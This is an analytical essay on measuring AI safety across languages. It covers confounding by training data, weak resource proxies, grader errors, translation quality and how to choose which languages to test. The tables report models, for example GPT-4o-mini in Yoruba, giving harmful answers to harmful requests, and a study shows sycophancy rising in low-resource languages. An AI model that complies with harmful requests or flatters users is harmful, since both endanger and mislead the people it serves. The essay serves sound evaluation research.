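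*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical ability, avoids part of this problem by measuring fertility as a model's deviation from the average of all models in the same language. Typological distance is the same for every model, so it can't correlate with this measure. The analysis therefore tests only whether a model does better in a language such as Thai when it splits Thai into fewer tokens than other models do. Training data remains a confounder, because a developer who gave Thai more room in the tokenizer probably also trained on more Thai.

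### A brain-imaging study with three languages

Collinearity was far worse in a study from outside safety research. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince*: 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. They ran the text through seven language models and measured how well each model's internal representations predicted the listeners' brain activity. They call this alignment, which here has nothing to do with safety. A value of 1 means that the predictions are as good as the noise in the scans allows. These are the results for four of the models:

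| Model | Main training language | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | English | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| XLM-R | Many | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The first two models do best in English and worst in Chinese. This could be because they were trained on little Chinese or because Chinese grammar is so unlike English grammar. Guo and colleagues measured typological distance as the share of grammatical features, out of up to 195, on which two languages differ. The distance is 0.21 between English and French, 0.44 between French and Chinese, and 0.48 between English and Chinese.

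For the English-dominant models, typological distance and training share were correlated at 0.89. That gives a variance inflation factor of about 4.8, so standard errors are about 2.2 times as large as they would be with uncorrelated predictors. The study had three languages and would need about 4.8 times as many to make up for that.

Three languages are too few even without the collinearity. A regression on distance and training share has three coefficients, counting the intercept, so it can fit any three averages exactly. Guo and colleagues put the residual degrees of freedom at about one and say that the effect of distance needs confirmation in at least ten languages.

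They nevertheless report partial correlations, which measure the association with one predictor after removing what the other accounts for. These were −0.34 for distance and −0.47 for training share, so they conclude that training share explains more. (The negative sign for training share makes sense only if higher values mean less training data.) The p-values depend on the large number of participants, but adding participants can't show what would happen in a fourth language.

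As a stricter check, they resampled whole languages 10,000 times and got an interval of −0.78 to −0.09 for the effect of distance. But resampling three languages can produce only ten different sets, nine of which contain just one or two distinct languages, so the interval provides very little information. The same is true of their finding that distance matters 2.3 times as much in a brain region associated with grammar as in one associated with meaning, because each slope is fitted to three points.

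The comparison between models is much better evidence. Baichuan2 has the same size and architecture as LLaMA-2, but its training data is about 55% Chinese, while LLaMA-2's is about 90% English. Baichuan2 reverses the pattern. A different institution scanned the listeners of each language, but the listeners, the scanners and the distance between English and Chinese are the same for both models, so none of these can explain the reversal. This supports the first half of the title, that alignment tracks training data, although the evidence comes from one pair of models whose tokenizers also differ.

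This does not rule out typology as an explanation. GPT-2 was an English-only model, yet it did much better in French than in Chinese. LLaMA-2's training data was 0.16% French and 0.13% Chinese, according to *All Languages Matter* (2023), and its alignment was 0.70 in French and 0.50 in Chinese. Such a small difference in data is unlikely to explain the gap in alignment, but French's similarity to English in grammar, vocabulary or script could.

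In one comparison, however, Baichuan2 does better in English than in French, although French is slightly closer to Chinese. It was probably trained on far more English than French, and the difference in performance is only about one standard error. The paper's abstract also says that typological distance is associated with lower alignment independently of training data, which contradicts the title.

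The study also treats fertility as a mediator. The model layer that best predicts brain activity comes 1.8 layers later for Chinese, and controlling for fertility reduces this gap to 0.7. Guo and colleagues call the 60% reduction an upper bound on fertility's causal effect, because fertility also correlates with how much information each word carries.

### Poor measures of resource level

Controlling for resource level removes confounding only if the measure is accurate, and the usual proxy, a language's share of Common Crawl, is imperfect. Common Crawl uses a detector that recognizes 160 languages, runs it only on HTML pages and reports each page's main language. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English.

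Takase and Honda estimated what several models had actually trained on. They had each model generate 100,000 random texts and assumed that the languages of those texts reflect the training data. For Llama 2, whose developer published the mix, the estimated and published rankings of languages had a correlation of about 0.8. Here are the estimates for two model families, next to the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues found:

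| Language | Common Crawl share | Llama 3.1, estimated share | Llama-3.1-8B refusal | Qwen2.5, estimated share | Qwen2.5-7B refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.0% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 77.7% | 89.5% |
| Russian | 9.8% | 0.4% | 86.9% | 0.8% | 86.4% |
| German | 6.4% | 0.3% | 81.3% | 0.6% | 87.2% |
| Japanese | 4.2% | 1.8% | 57.0% | 0.8% | 80.8% |
| Chinese | 4.1% | 2.6% | 82.0% | 16.2% | 81.3% |
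| Dutch | 1.9% | 0.1% | 88.3% | 0.1% | 85.3% |

For some languages, the amount of text in Common Crawl is a poor proxy for the amount in a model's training data. Common Crawl has more than twice as much Russian as Chinese, but Qwen2.5 seems to have been trained on about 20 times as much Chinese as Russian.

The estimates also make a lack of Japanese text an unlikely cause of Llama's low refusal rate in Japanese, since Llama 3.1 was apparently trained on several times as much Japanese as Russian or German. A lack of Japanese safety examples is still a possible cause. More generally, the amount of text doesn't seem to explain the differences within the high tier. By these estimates, even Dutch, at 0.1%, had around 15 billion tokens in Llama's training data, which may be enough that more would make little difference.

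In older models, a general classification of languages by resources can be a weak proxy for the training data. *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal, 2024) compared a widely used six-level classification with the training data of five models. The correlation was 0.52 for mBERT, 0.48 for XLM-R, 0.37 for BLOOM, 0.31 for XGLM and 0.18 for GPT-3. If the paper used raw percentages, in which English has by far the largest share, these figures understate how well the classification orders the languages.

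When a proxy is poor, controlling for it leaves some of the confounding in place, which is called residual confounding. Suppose script has no effect on refusal but correlates at r with the true resource level. The proxy correlates at c with the true level, and its errors are random. Then

share of the false script effect that remains = (1 − c²) ÷ (1 − c²r²)

With r = 0.5, this gives:

| Correlation of the proxy with the true level | False effect remaining |
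|---|---|
| 0.18 | 98% |
| 0.52 | 78% |
| 0.80 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 13% |

Even a proxy for resource level that correlates with the true level at 0.8 would leave almost half of the false effect. Sorting languages into tiers loses further information. Most studies therefore can't control for resource level as fully as the phrase "after controlling for resource level" implies.

### What a larger sample solves

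*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) makes a much stronger attempt to separate grammar from data. It tests machine translation into 124 languages with two models, NLLB-200 and Tower+. Its regressions use the 52 target languages with complete data, each translated from seven source languages, giving 364 rows.

The most interesting predictor is head-finality, the tendency to put the main word of a phrase last, as Japanese does. An increase of one standard deviation in head-finality was associated with a drop in translation quality of 2.6 points for NLLB-200 and 3.1 for Tower+, on a scale of 0 to 100. These estimates control for the amount of text, relatedness to the source language, a shared script and variety of vocabulary. Fertility had no significant effect after controlling for the other factors.

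With 52 languages, there are enough exceptions to the usual pattern for the regression to estimate these effects separately. But head-finality has only one value per target language, so treating the 364 rows as independent overstates the evidence. The reported test for NLLB-200 corresponds to an effect of 5.2 standard errors. If the regression errors for a target language were the same whatever the source language, the figure would be 5.2 ÷ √7, or about 2.0, which is borderline. The correct value is between the two. Many head-final languages are also related to one another, which weakens the evidence further.

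Adding more languages to a study doesn't correct a poor proxy for the amount of training text. Hirak and colleagues base their proxy on Common Crawl and call it a very rough approximation. They also tried to reconstruct the real training mix of NLLB-200 but found the result too unreliable to use. If head-final languages have less training text than the proxy indicates, some of the apparent effect of grammar is due to the amount of data.

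A large sample can make a false effect look more convincing. Suppose again that script has no effect on refusal, and that the true resource level correlates at 0.6 with refusal and 0.5 with script. The researcher controls for a proxy that correlates at 0.52 with the true level. With 23 languages, the false effect of script would typically be about 1.1 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. With 124 languages, it would typically be about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 1% level.

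Testing many languages doesn't help either if the analysis takes one predictor at a time. *Language Unalignability* (2026) cites a translation test in 204 languages by Lian and colleagues. Language family and resource class each accounted for 41% of the variance in quality when translating from English, while script accounted for 17% and wasn't significant. The paper argues that script should have mattered if the writing system were the main problem. But these were separate tests, so the two 41% figures could largely be the same variance counted twice. Lian and colleagues also note that script is mixed up with resource availability.

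Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal tested topic classification in about 200 languages, separating those a model had trained on from those with no documented training data. Among the languages that models had seen, the amount of training data was usually the best predictor of performance. Among the unseen languages, where that amount is zero or close to it, the best predictor was script or family. This suggests that script and family matter when a model has to rely on what it learned from other languages, at least for older models and a simple task. It doesn't show how much they matter for languages like Swahili or Khmer, where current models have seen only a little text.

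## Translation and grading errors that differ by language

The comparisons of published refusal rates so far did not account for errors in translating prompts and grading answers. Both kinds of error tend to be more common in languages with little text. Errors that are equally common in every language mostly shrink the measured gaps between languages, but errors that are more common in languages with less text can produce a false gap or hide a real one.

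### How grading errors create or hide a gap

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly labels as something else. The rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model refuses half of harmful requests in both English and Khmer. In English, the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, so its two kinds of error cancel and the measured refusal rate is 50%. In Khmer, its specificity is the same but its sensitivity is only 80%, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%. With 572 prompts per language, this false gap of 7.5 points would be statistically significant (p is about 0.01), and adding more prompts would make it look more certain.

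Now suppose the true rate in Khmer is 30%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% but a specificity of 80%. The measured rate is again 42.5%, so a real gap of 20 points appears to be 7.5 points. The published figures are the same in both cases, and researchers could distinguish the two only by checking the grader in Khmer.

### The audit in the 23-language study

Aziz and colleagues had people label 600 of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had graded, and the human labels matched the model's grades on 92.5% of them. The researchers give results by language, but the audit covers only the six low-resource languages, with 100 answers in each.

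| Language | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 97% | 0.93 |
| Amharic | 95% | 0.83 |
| Khmer | 95% | 0.86 |
| Yoruba | 91% | 0.75 |
| Sinhala | 89% | 0.71 |
| Burmese | 88% | 0.63 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The correction matters here because people found only 127 refusals among the 600 answers, so a grader that never reported a refusal would have agreed with them 79% of the time.

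GPT-4o-mini caught 114 of the 127 refusals, a sensitivity of 90%. It wrongly labeled 32 of the other 473 answers as refusals, a specificity of 93%. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between tiers, because the grader's sensitivity would have to be about 49% for the low tier's true refusal rate to equal the high tier's 87.9%.

The grader probably works better in English, though. If a grader is better than chance, the refusal rate measured with it can't exceed its sensitivity. Gemma's refusal rate in English was 97.9% when graded by GPT-4o-mini, so the grader's sensitivity in English must be about 98% or more, while the 95% interval for its sensitivity in the low-resource languages has an upper limit of 94%. The audit may also overstate the grader's accuracy, because the annotators saw a machine translation beside each original answer, and a bad translation could mislead them.

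### Japanese and Korean under other graders

Aziz and colleagues also regraded the answers with two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. This changes the picture for Japanese and Korean, in which Llama-3.1-8B seemed unusually unsafe. These are Llama's refusal rates according to each grader:

| Language | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
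| Chinese | 82.0% | 83.0% | 96.3% |
| Japanese | 57.0% | 65.0% | 95.3% |
| Korean | 50.5% | 57.5% | 95.6% |
| Thai | 71.3% | 76.2% | 88.4% |
| Hindi | 67.0% | 71.9% | 84.3% |

The anomaly disappears when PolyGuard grades the responses, so it may be a grading error rather than an effect of grammar, script or training data. It isn't clear which grader is right, because the human audit didn't include Japanese or Korean. Llama may often decline in these languages but then add some useful content. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to count such answers as non-refusals, while PolyGuard may count more of them as refusals.

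The choice of grader also affects Llama's gap between the high and medium tiers. When the medium tier is limited to the four languages that PolyGuard covers, the gap is 16 points with GPT-4o-mini and 5 with PolyGuard. The drop to the low tier depends much less on the grader. PolyGuard covers none of the low-tier languages, but Qwen3Guard covers four, and under its grading Llama's refusal rate in those four is 44 points below the high-tier average.

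### Agreement with native speakers

Akinode and colleagues ran a tougher audit of grading in African languages. Three native speakers of each language labeled five models' answers to the same 50 harmful prompts as refusals, harmful answers or deflections. The main grader, GPT-4.1, matched the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 61% in Yoruba and 57% in Amharic. Newer graders were only slightly better, with average agreement over six languages of 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1. These figures are lower than the 92.5% above partly because there were three labels instead of two.

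The published tables suggest that these errors hid a large gap. The table below compares GPT-4o's refusal rate as graded by GPT-4.1 on the 343 prompts written in Nigeria, the hardest of the three sets, with its rate as graded by the native speakers on their 50 prompts.

| Language | Agreement on GPT-4o's answers | Refusal rate, GPT-4.1 as grader | Refusal rate, native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
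| Swahili | 82% | 60% | 48% |
| Hausa | 73% | 60% | 42% |
| Chichewa | 60% | 57% | 22% |
| Amharic | 52% | 39% | 6% |
| Yoruba | 51% | 47% | 8% |
| Igbo | 45% | 52% | 4% |

Swahili's rate is 13 points higher than Yoruba's under the automatic grader and 40 points higher under native speakers. The two graded different prompts, and the 50 that native speakers graded may have been unusually hard, which would lower their rates in every language. But that wouldn't easily explain why the automatic and native-speaker rates differ by 12 points in Swahili and 48 in Igbo.

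Automatic graders can agree closely with native speakers in some languages other than English. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the kappa between an automatic grader and native speakers on whether an answer was safe was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 answers, and GPT-4o's kappa with them averaged 0.63 across its languages. *IndicSafe* used four labels, so its kappa isn't directly comparable with those in *IndicSafeEval*.

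Many researchers skip this check in the languages where it matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that 23 compared the grader with human labels or expert judgments in at least one language, which in some cases was English. One paper built a grader for five languages but validated it only on English dialogues. The survey also cites a study by Fu and Liu in which graders' consistency across 25 languages averaged about 0.3 on a similar scale and was worst in low-resource languages.

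### Translated prompts

Aziz and colleagues checked their Google translations by translating them back into English. For harmful prompts, the back-translations' average similarity to the originals was 95.1 out of 100 in the high tier (excluding English), 94.4 in the medium tier and 91.8 in the low tier. Khmer scored lowest, at 88.1.

Translation quality falls with resource level, but it doesn't closely match refusal rates. Sinhala scores 94.5, higher than Chinese or Japanese, yet Qwen refuses about 41% of harmful requests in Sinhala and 81% in the other two.

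Back-translation can miss errors, however. Yoruba uses marks above and below letters to distinguish words: *ọkọ* means "husband", *ọkọ́* means "hoe" and *ọkọ̀* means "vehicle". Akinode and colleagues avoided Google Translate for Yoruba because it doesn't reliably preserve these marks. A translation system can often infer the missing marks from context, so the back-translated English may look fine even if a weaker model couldn't interpret the Yoruba.

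### Yoruba and refusal without understanding

In Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refuses 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. The 95% interval for this 3.7-point difference runs from about −2 to 10, so Qwen's refusals in Yoruba may not depend on whether a request is harmful. Gemma also refuses many harmless Yoruba requests (30.4%), but it refuses 66.6% of harmful ones, so its refusals depend at least partly on harm.

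Qwen may not understand much Yoruba. Under the grader's instructions, an answer counts as a refusal if the model says it cannot help, but not if the answer is garbled or irrelevant. Failing to understand can push the refusal rate up or down, depending on how the model reacts. If Qwen tends to apologize in Yoruba and ramble in Amharic, poor comprehension could explain both its 43.5% refusal rate in Yoruba and its 4.4% rate in Amharic. Checking this would require reading the answers.

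Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In each language, two native speakers scored a sample of about 120 answers per model, rating harmfulness separately from whether the model had understood the prompt.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
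|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Llama-3.1-8B refused less often in Yoruba than in English but also gave fewer harmful answers, so whether it looks less safe in Yoruba depends on the measure. Neither result is good evidence about its safety, because it understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts. GPT-4o-mini is a much clearer safety failure, because it understood most of the Yoruba prompts and gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English.

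The comprehension scores are also imperfect. They put GPT-4o-mini's comprehension of the English prompts at only 50%, which is hard to believe. The model refused 47% of them, so the annotators probably counted many refusals as failures to understand. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers in the 23-language study, and its 72% in Yoruba suggests that it misread some of them.

### The forced-choice metric

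The sycophancy study by Shah and colleagues avoids graders altogether, because the model writes nothing and only assigns probabilities to an agreeing and a disagreeing answer. The score of an answer with N tokens is

score = (log-probability of token 1 + … + log-probability of token N) ÷ N

and the model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answer scores higher. Shah and colleagues say that this completely isolates safety from fluency. It does remove garbled answers and grading errors, but the score still depends on the tokenizer.

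Dividing by N keeps long answers from losing just because they are long. If a tokenizer splits both answers twice as finely and their total log-probabilities stay the same, both scores halve and the verdict doesn't change. The trouble starts when it splits one answer more than the other:

| | Agreeing answer | Disagreeing answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse splitting | −30 ÷ 20 = −1.50 | −35 ÷ 25 = −1.40 | Disagreeing |
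| Fine splitting | −30 ÷ 40 = −0.75 | −35 ÷ 35 = −1.00 | Agreeing |

The totals are the same in both rows because finer splitting has added only tokens with log-probabilities close to zero, though it has added more of them to the agreeing answer.

This could easily happen, because agreeing answers tend to repeat the user's words. In one of the study's examples, a user praises "strict authoritarian governments" over "messy democracies", and only the agreeing answer repeats these phrases. A model can assign high probability to a word copied from the prompt, and in a language with high tokenizer fertility each copied word adds several easily predicted tokens. The metric could therefore show more sycophancy in such languages even if the model's tendency to agree were the same. Shah and colleagues could test this by scoring the answers by total log-probability or by log-probability per character.

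The metric can also mistake confusion for sycophancy. A model that understands neither answer will choose on superficial grounds and may pick the sycophantic one about half the time. Sycophancy in the study rises from 20–37% in high-resource languages to 35–57% in zero-shot ones, which is roughly what growing confusion would produce. Pairs in which the user is right would be a useful control, because a sycophantic model would still agree with nearly all of those users, but a confused one wouldn't.

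Translation errors can also affect which answer is chosen, by making one sound less natural. Two annotators per language reviewed the translations and agreed 90% of the time, but the study reports this only as an average over all 38 languages. High agreement also doesn't show that the translations are good, because two annotators can agree that a translation is bad.

### Reducing and correcting the errors

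The most direct remedy is for native speakers to audit the grader in every language, including English, by reading the original answers. These audits need to be fairly large. In the 23-language study, 100 answers per language contained about 21 refusals on average. With that many refusals, an estimated sensitivity of 90% would have a confidence interval from about 71% to 97%. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 points takes about 140 refusals per language.

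With good estimates of the error rates, an analyst can solve the misclassification formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for evaluations by language models. Correcting the low tier's average with the audit's error rates barely changes it, from 43.9% to 44.7%. But correcting Qwen's 4.4% in Amharic with the same rates gives −2.8%, which is impossible. Error rates pooled over six languages and three models evidently don't apply to Qwen's Amharic answers.

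Pooling can even widen a false gap between languages. In the English and Khmer example, where both true rates are 50%, the pooled sensitivity is 87.5%. Correcting both languages with it gives 54.5% and 45.5%, a gap of 9.1 points, up from 7.5 before correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models. In one test, using shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The bias grows as the denominator of the correction formula shrinks, so it is largest for poor graders.

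Graders can also fail to return a judgment, which error rates do not capture. When *AfriGuard* tried language models as graders, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. A study that drops these cases scores only the answers that the grader judged, so it should report how many are missing in each language.

Harmless control prompts can show that a model refuses indiscriminately, as Qwen does in Yoruba. Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones also cancels any false refusals that the grader reports equally often for both. But the difference depends on the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues used everyday instructions, while Akinode and colleagues used harmless prompts worded much like the harmful ones. In English, GPT-5.2 refused 99% of the translated harmful prompts and 72% of the similarly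 worded harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 79% and 59%. The difference is 27 points in English and 20 in Yoruba, so the two languages are closer on this measure than on refusal of harmful prompts alone.

The difference also depends on the grader. In the four low-resource languages that Qwen3Guard covers, Qwen's average difference is 22 points when GPT-4o-mini grades the responses and 11 when Qwen3Guard does, mostly because Qwen3Guard labels more responses as harmless refusals.

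Native speakers can avoid translation errors by writing the prompts in their own language, but the prompts are then no longer parallel, and one language may get harder requests than another. Using both kinds of prompts helps, because if a model does badly on translated prompts in a language but well on native ones of similar severity, the translation is a likely cause.

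## Choosing which languages to test

Even with perfect translations and graders, a test measures refusal only in the languages it includes. How much you can learn from it about other languages depends on how the researchers chose the tested languages, and the right choice depends on what they want to know.

### What the sample should estimate

| Question | Languages to test |
|---|---|
| How often does the model refuse in an average language? | A random sample of the world's languages |
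| How often does it refuse for an average user? | The languages with the most users, weighted by number of users |
| How low does refusal get? | The languages in which the model seems most likely to fail |
| Does more text raise refusal? | Languages that differ in amount of text but are otherwise alike |

The answers can differ widely. Qwen2.5-7B's unweighted average across the 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested is 67.4%. If 60% of a product's users wrote in English, 30% in Spanish and 10% in Hindi, the average weighted by users would be 86.0%. The model's worst result is 4.4%, in Amharic.

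None of these figures estimates the average over the world's languages. *Phenomenon-based language sampling* (Miestamo, 2025) cites a catalogue of more than 8,000 languages. The great majority have less text online than any of the 23. A company might not care about the average over all languages, since few people use a chatbot in most of them.

The languages where a model behaves worst are hard to find by random sampling. A 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of languages requires 59 randomly chosen languages. Resource level is an imperfect guide to where to look. Japanese has plenty of text, but in the joint government test *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, only about half of the answers to jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable for at least one of the two models. A sensible approach is to try a few prompts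 in many languages, then run a full test in the languages where the models did badly. The full test needs new prompts, because some of the bad results in the first round will be due to chance.

### How linguists choose languages

Linguists were choosing which languages to study long before AI researchers were. Joseph Greenberg based his 1963 universals of grammar on 30 languages spread across every inhabited continent. He found, for example, that languages that put the verb before the object tend to have prepositions ("in the house") rather than postpositions ("the house in"). Sampling widely guards against mistaking a feature of one family or region for a general rule. But Greenberg chose the 30 largely for convenience, and six of them were Indo-European.

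Matthew Dryer uses a more systematic method, counting genera instead of languages. A genus is a group of languages whose common ancestor lived roughly 3,500 to 4,000 years ago, such as Germanic or Romance. According to WALS, the World Atlas of Language Structures, genera are meant to be comparable in age across the world, unlike language families.

*Counting genera vs. counting languages* (Dryer, 2000) explains that a few huge genera can distort a count of languages. About 42% of languages use subject-verb-object order, but only about 26% of genera do. Most of the difference comes from two genera, Bantoid in Africa and Oceanic in the Pacific, which together have over 1,100 languages. Dryer also ran a simulation in which he gave each genus one of two imaginary traits, with both traits equally common among genera. In 15% of the trials, one trait still ended up in more than 60% of languages.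 When he made genera in the same family likely to share a trait, this happened in 31% of the trials.

Counting genera doesn't account for language contact, so Dryer also divides the world into six large areas and requires a pattern to hold in each. Among genera with subject-verb-object order, 45 put the possessor after the noun ("the house of the king") and 26 put it before ("the king's house"). That majority comes entirely from Africa, where the count is 26 to 5; elsewhere it is 19 to 21. Dryer admits that his genera rest partly on educated guesses.

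The 23-language study would fail Dryer's test for any claim about grammar, because it includes no language native to the Americas, Australia or New Guinea. Its languages belong to 15 genera, and giving each genus equal weight lowers Qwen's average refusal rate from 67.4% to 63.9%.

But one of Dryer's reasons for counting genera doesn't apply to refusal. He can treat a genus as a unit because its languages usually share the trait he is studying. Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic all belong to the Semitic genus, but Qwen's refusal rate is 82.5% in Arabic, 69.6% in Hebrew and 4.4% in Amharic. If a researcher tested only one Semitic language, the result would depend heavily on which one they chose.

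Jan Rijkhoff and Dik Bakker developed a method for variety samples, which aim to capture as many kinds of language as possible, including rare ones. The method gives each language family a number of places based on how much its family tree branches. With one standard catalogue of languages, a sample of 200 would include 31 Austronesian languages, seven Indo-European ones and Basque, which has no known relatives. Probability samples instead aim for languages that are as independent as possible, so that standard statistical tests apply. Miestamo considers them "more or less obsolete" in typology, because statistical models can now adjust for relatedness in a larger sample.

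These methods correct for accidents of history, which isn't always appropriate. A study estimating the share of existing languages in which a model is unsafe should count each of the hundreds of Bantoid languages separately, but a study testing whether word order affects refusal should not.

### What "typologically diverse" means in practice

Papers on language technology often justify their choice of languages by calling it typologically diverse. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) searched titles and abstracts for such claims and found 194 candidate papers, of which 110 made the claim. Four of those didn't name their languages, and the rest used a median of 11 languages.

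The papers did not define diversity in the same way. Many gave no justification, some counted language families, and most of the others described the diversity of their languages only after choosing them. English, German, Russian and Finnish were the most common choices, each appearing in more than half of the papers. No language from the Americas appeared in more than ten papers. The set with the smallest average structural distance was English, French and Spanish.

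The survey didn't search the full text of papers, so it can't have found every claim. The habit has continued. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) bases its claim of typological diversity on families, scripts and regions. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) describes its set of four languages as maximally diverse, although two of them, English and French, share a family, a script and a basic word order.

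An unbalanced set of languages can distort an average. When a model was tested on matching sentences with their translations, one task in a popular benchmark, it averaged 77.3% over 41 languages. Of the 36 languages with data on how they inflect words, 28 relied strongly on suffixes. When Ploeger and colleagues grouped the languages by type of inflection and gave each group equal weight, the average fell to 64.9%. The new average isn't necessarily a better estimate, because one of the six groups was a single language, which scored 31.3% and received a sixth of the weight.

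### Choosing languages by structural distance

The same team developed a method for choosing diverse languages before testing, which Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*. It uses Grambank, a database of the grammar of 2,467 language varieties, which they convert into 209 yes-or-no features. The distance between two languages is

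distance = √(total features ÷ features known for both × features on which they differ)

If 150 of the 209 features have data for both languages, and the languages differ on 60 of them, the distance is √(209 ÷ 150 × 60), or about 9.1. Dividing by the number of features with data for both languages keeps poorly documented languages from looking alike just because there is less to compare. The distances can then be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

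There are two versions of the selection algorithm, MaxSum and MaxMin. Suppose you want three of these four imaginary languages:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | – |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

1. Both versions start with the language that has the largest total distance from all the others, which is D.
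2. Both then add the language farthest from D, which is A.
3. MaxSum adds the language with the largest total distance from those already chosen. B has 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 and C has 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so it adds B.
4. MaxMin instead looks at each candidate's distance from its nearest chosen language. That is 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C, so it adds C.

For a larger sample, you repeat the last step until you have enough languages. MaxSum suits a variety sample because it picks extreme cases, even if two of them are as similar as A and B. MaxMin avoids picking languages that are similar to each other, so it suits a probability sample. Neither method is certain to find the best possible set, because checking every combination would take too long.

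Ploeger and colleagues checked how well such samples represent the world's languages using a test in which models sort Bible verses by topic. The test covers 1,506 languages, so they could compare the average score over 20 chosen languages with the average over all of them. These results are for the large version of XLM-R, an older model trained on about 100 languages. The distances come from separate samples of 20 languages, drawn from all of Grambank.

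| Method of choosing 20 languages | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common in papers claiming diversity | 0.72 | 59.7% |
| Random | 0.75 | 12.4% |
| Random, spread over families | 0.75 | 8.6% |
| Random, spread over genera | 0.76 | 10.3% |
| MaxMin | 0.84 | 13.6% |
| MaxSum | 0.86 | 5.9% |
| All 1,506 languages | – | 10.1% |

Testing the usual languages overestimates average accuracy almost sixfold. The main reason is probably resource level, not grammar, since XLM-R was trained on most of the popular languages and few of the others.

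The table is less favorable to the new method than the paper suggests. Sampling across genera comes closer to the true average than MaxMin does. But the genera figure is an average over ten samples, and single samples varied by about 3 points, so the two methods seem about equally accurate here. The paper recommends MaxSum for worst cases because its estimate is deliberately pessimistic. But MaxSum selects languages with unusual grammar, and a model's worst language may have ordinary grammar and very little text.

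The paper argues against sampling by family because relatedness is a poor guide to structure. For 32% of the languages in Grambank, the most similar language belongs to a different family. In the survey's example, which uses another distance measure, Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese, so it is almost as far from Spanish, a relative, as from Japanese, which is unrelated. Families also vary enormously in size, and creoles don't fit neatly into any of them. Linguists avoid choosing languages by the features they want to study because that would be circular, but it isn't circular when the outcome is a model's score.

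This is a good argument for covering many kinds of grammar, but a weaker one if the goal is independent observations. Grambank has no information on vocabulary or script, and sharing either can make a model's errors in two languages correlated. Two languages could be far apart in Grambank and still share thousands of words. In the 2026 journal version, the researchers add that how representative a sample is depends heavily on which features are used to calculate the distances.

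### Why a diverse sample can hide the cause

Suppose that refusal depends only on how much text a language has. A model refuses 85% of harmful requests in every language with a lot of text and 35% in every language with little. A researcher picks 20 languages to cover as much grammatical variety as possible, ignoring how much text each has. Ten turn out to have grammar close to English's, and eight of those have a lot of text. The other ten have very different grammar, and only two of them have a lot of text.

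The average refusal rate is 75% in the first ten languages and 45% in the others. Grammar has no effect on the rate, but it seems to make a difference of 30 points. If each group had five languages with a lot of text and five with little, both averages would be 60%.

Structurally unusual languages tend to have little text, so choosing for diversity alone makes this problem worse. When Ploeger and colleagues used MaxSum to find the best language to add to each of five existing benchmarks, the result for three of them was Tariana, which is spoken in a remote part of the Brazilian Amazon. If a model did badly in Tariana, you couldn't tell whether the cause was the language's grammar or the lack of text.

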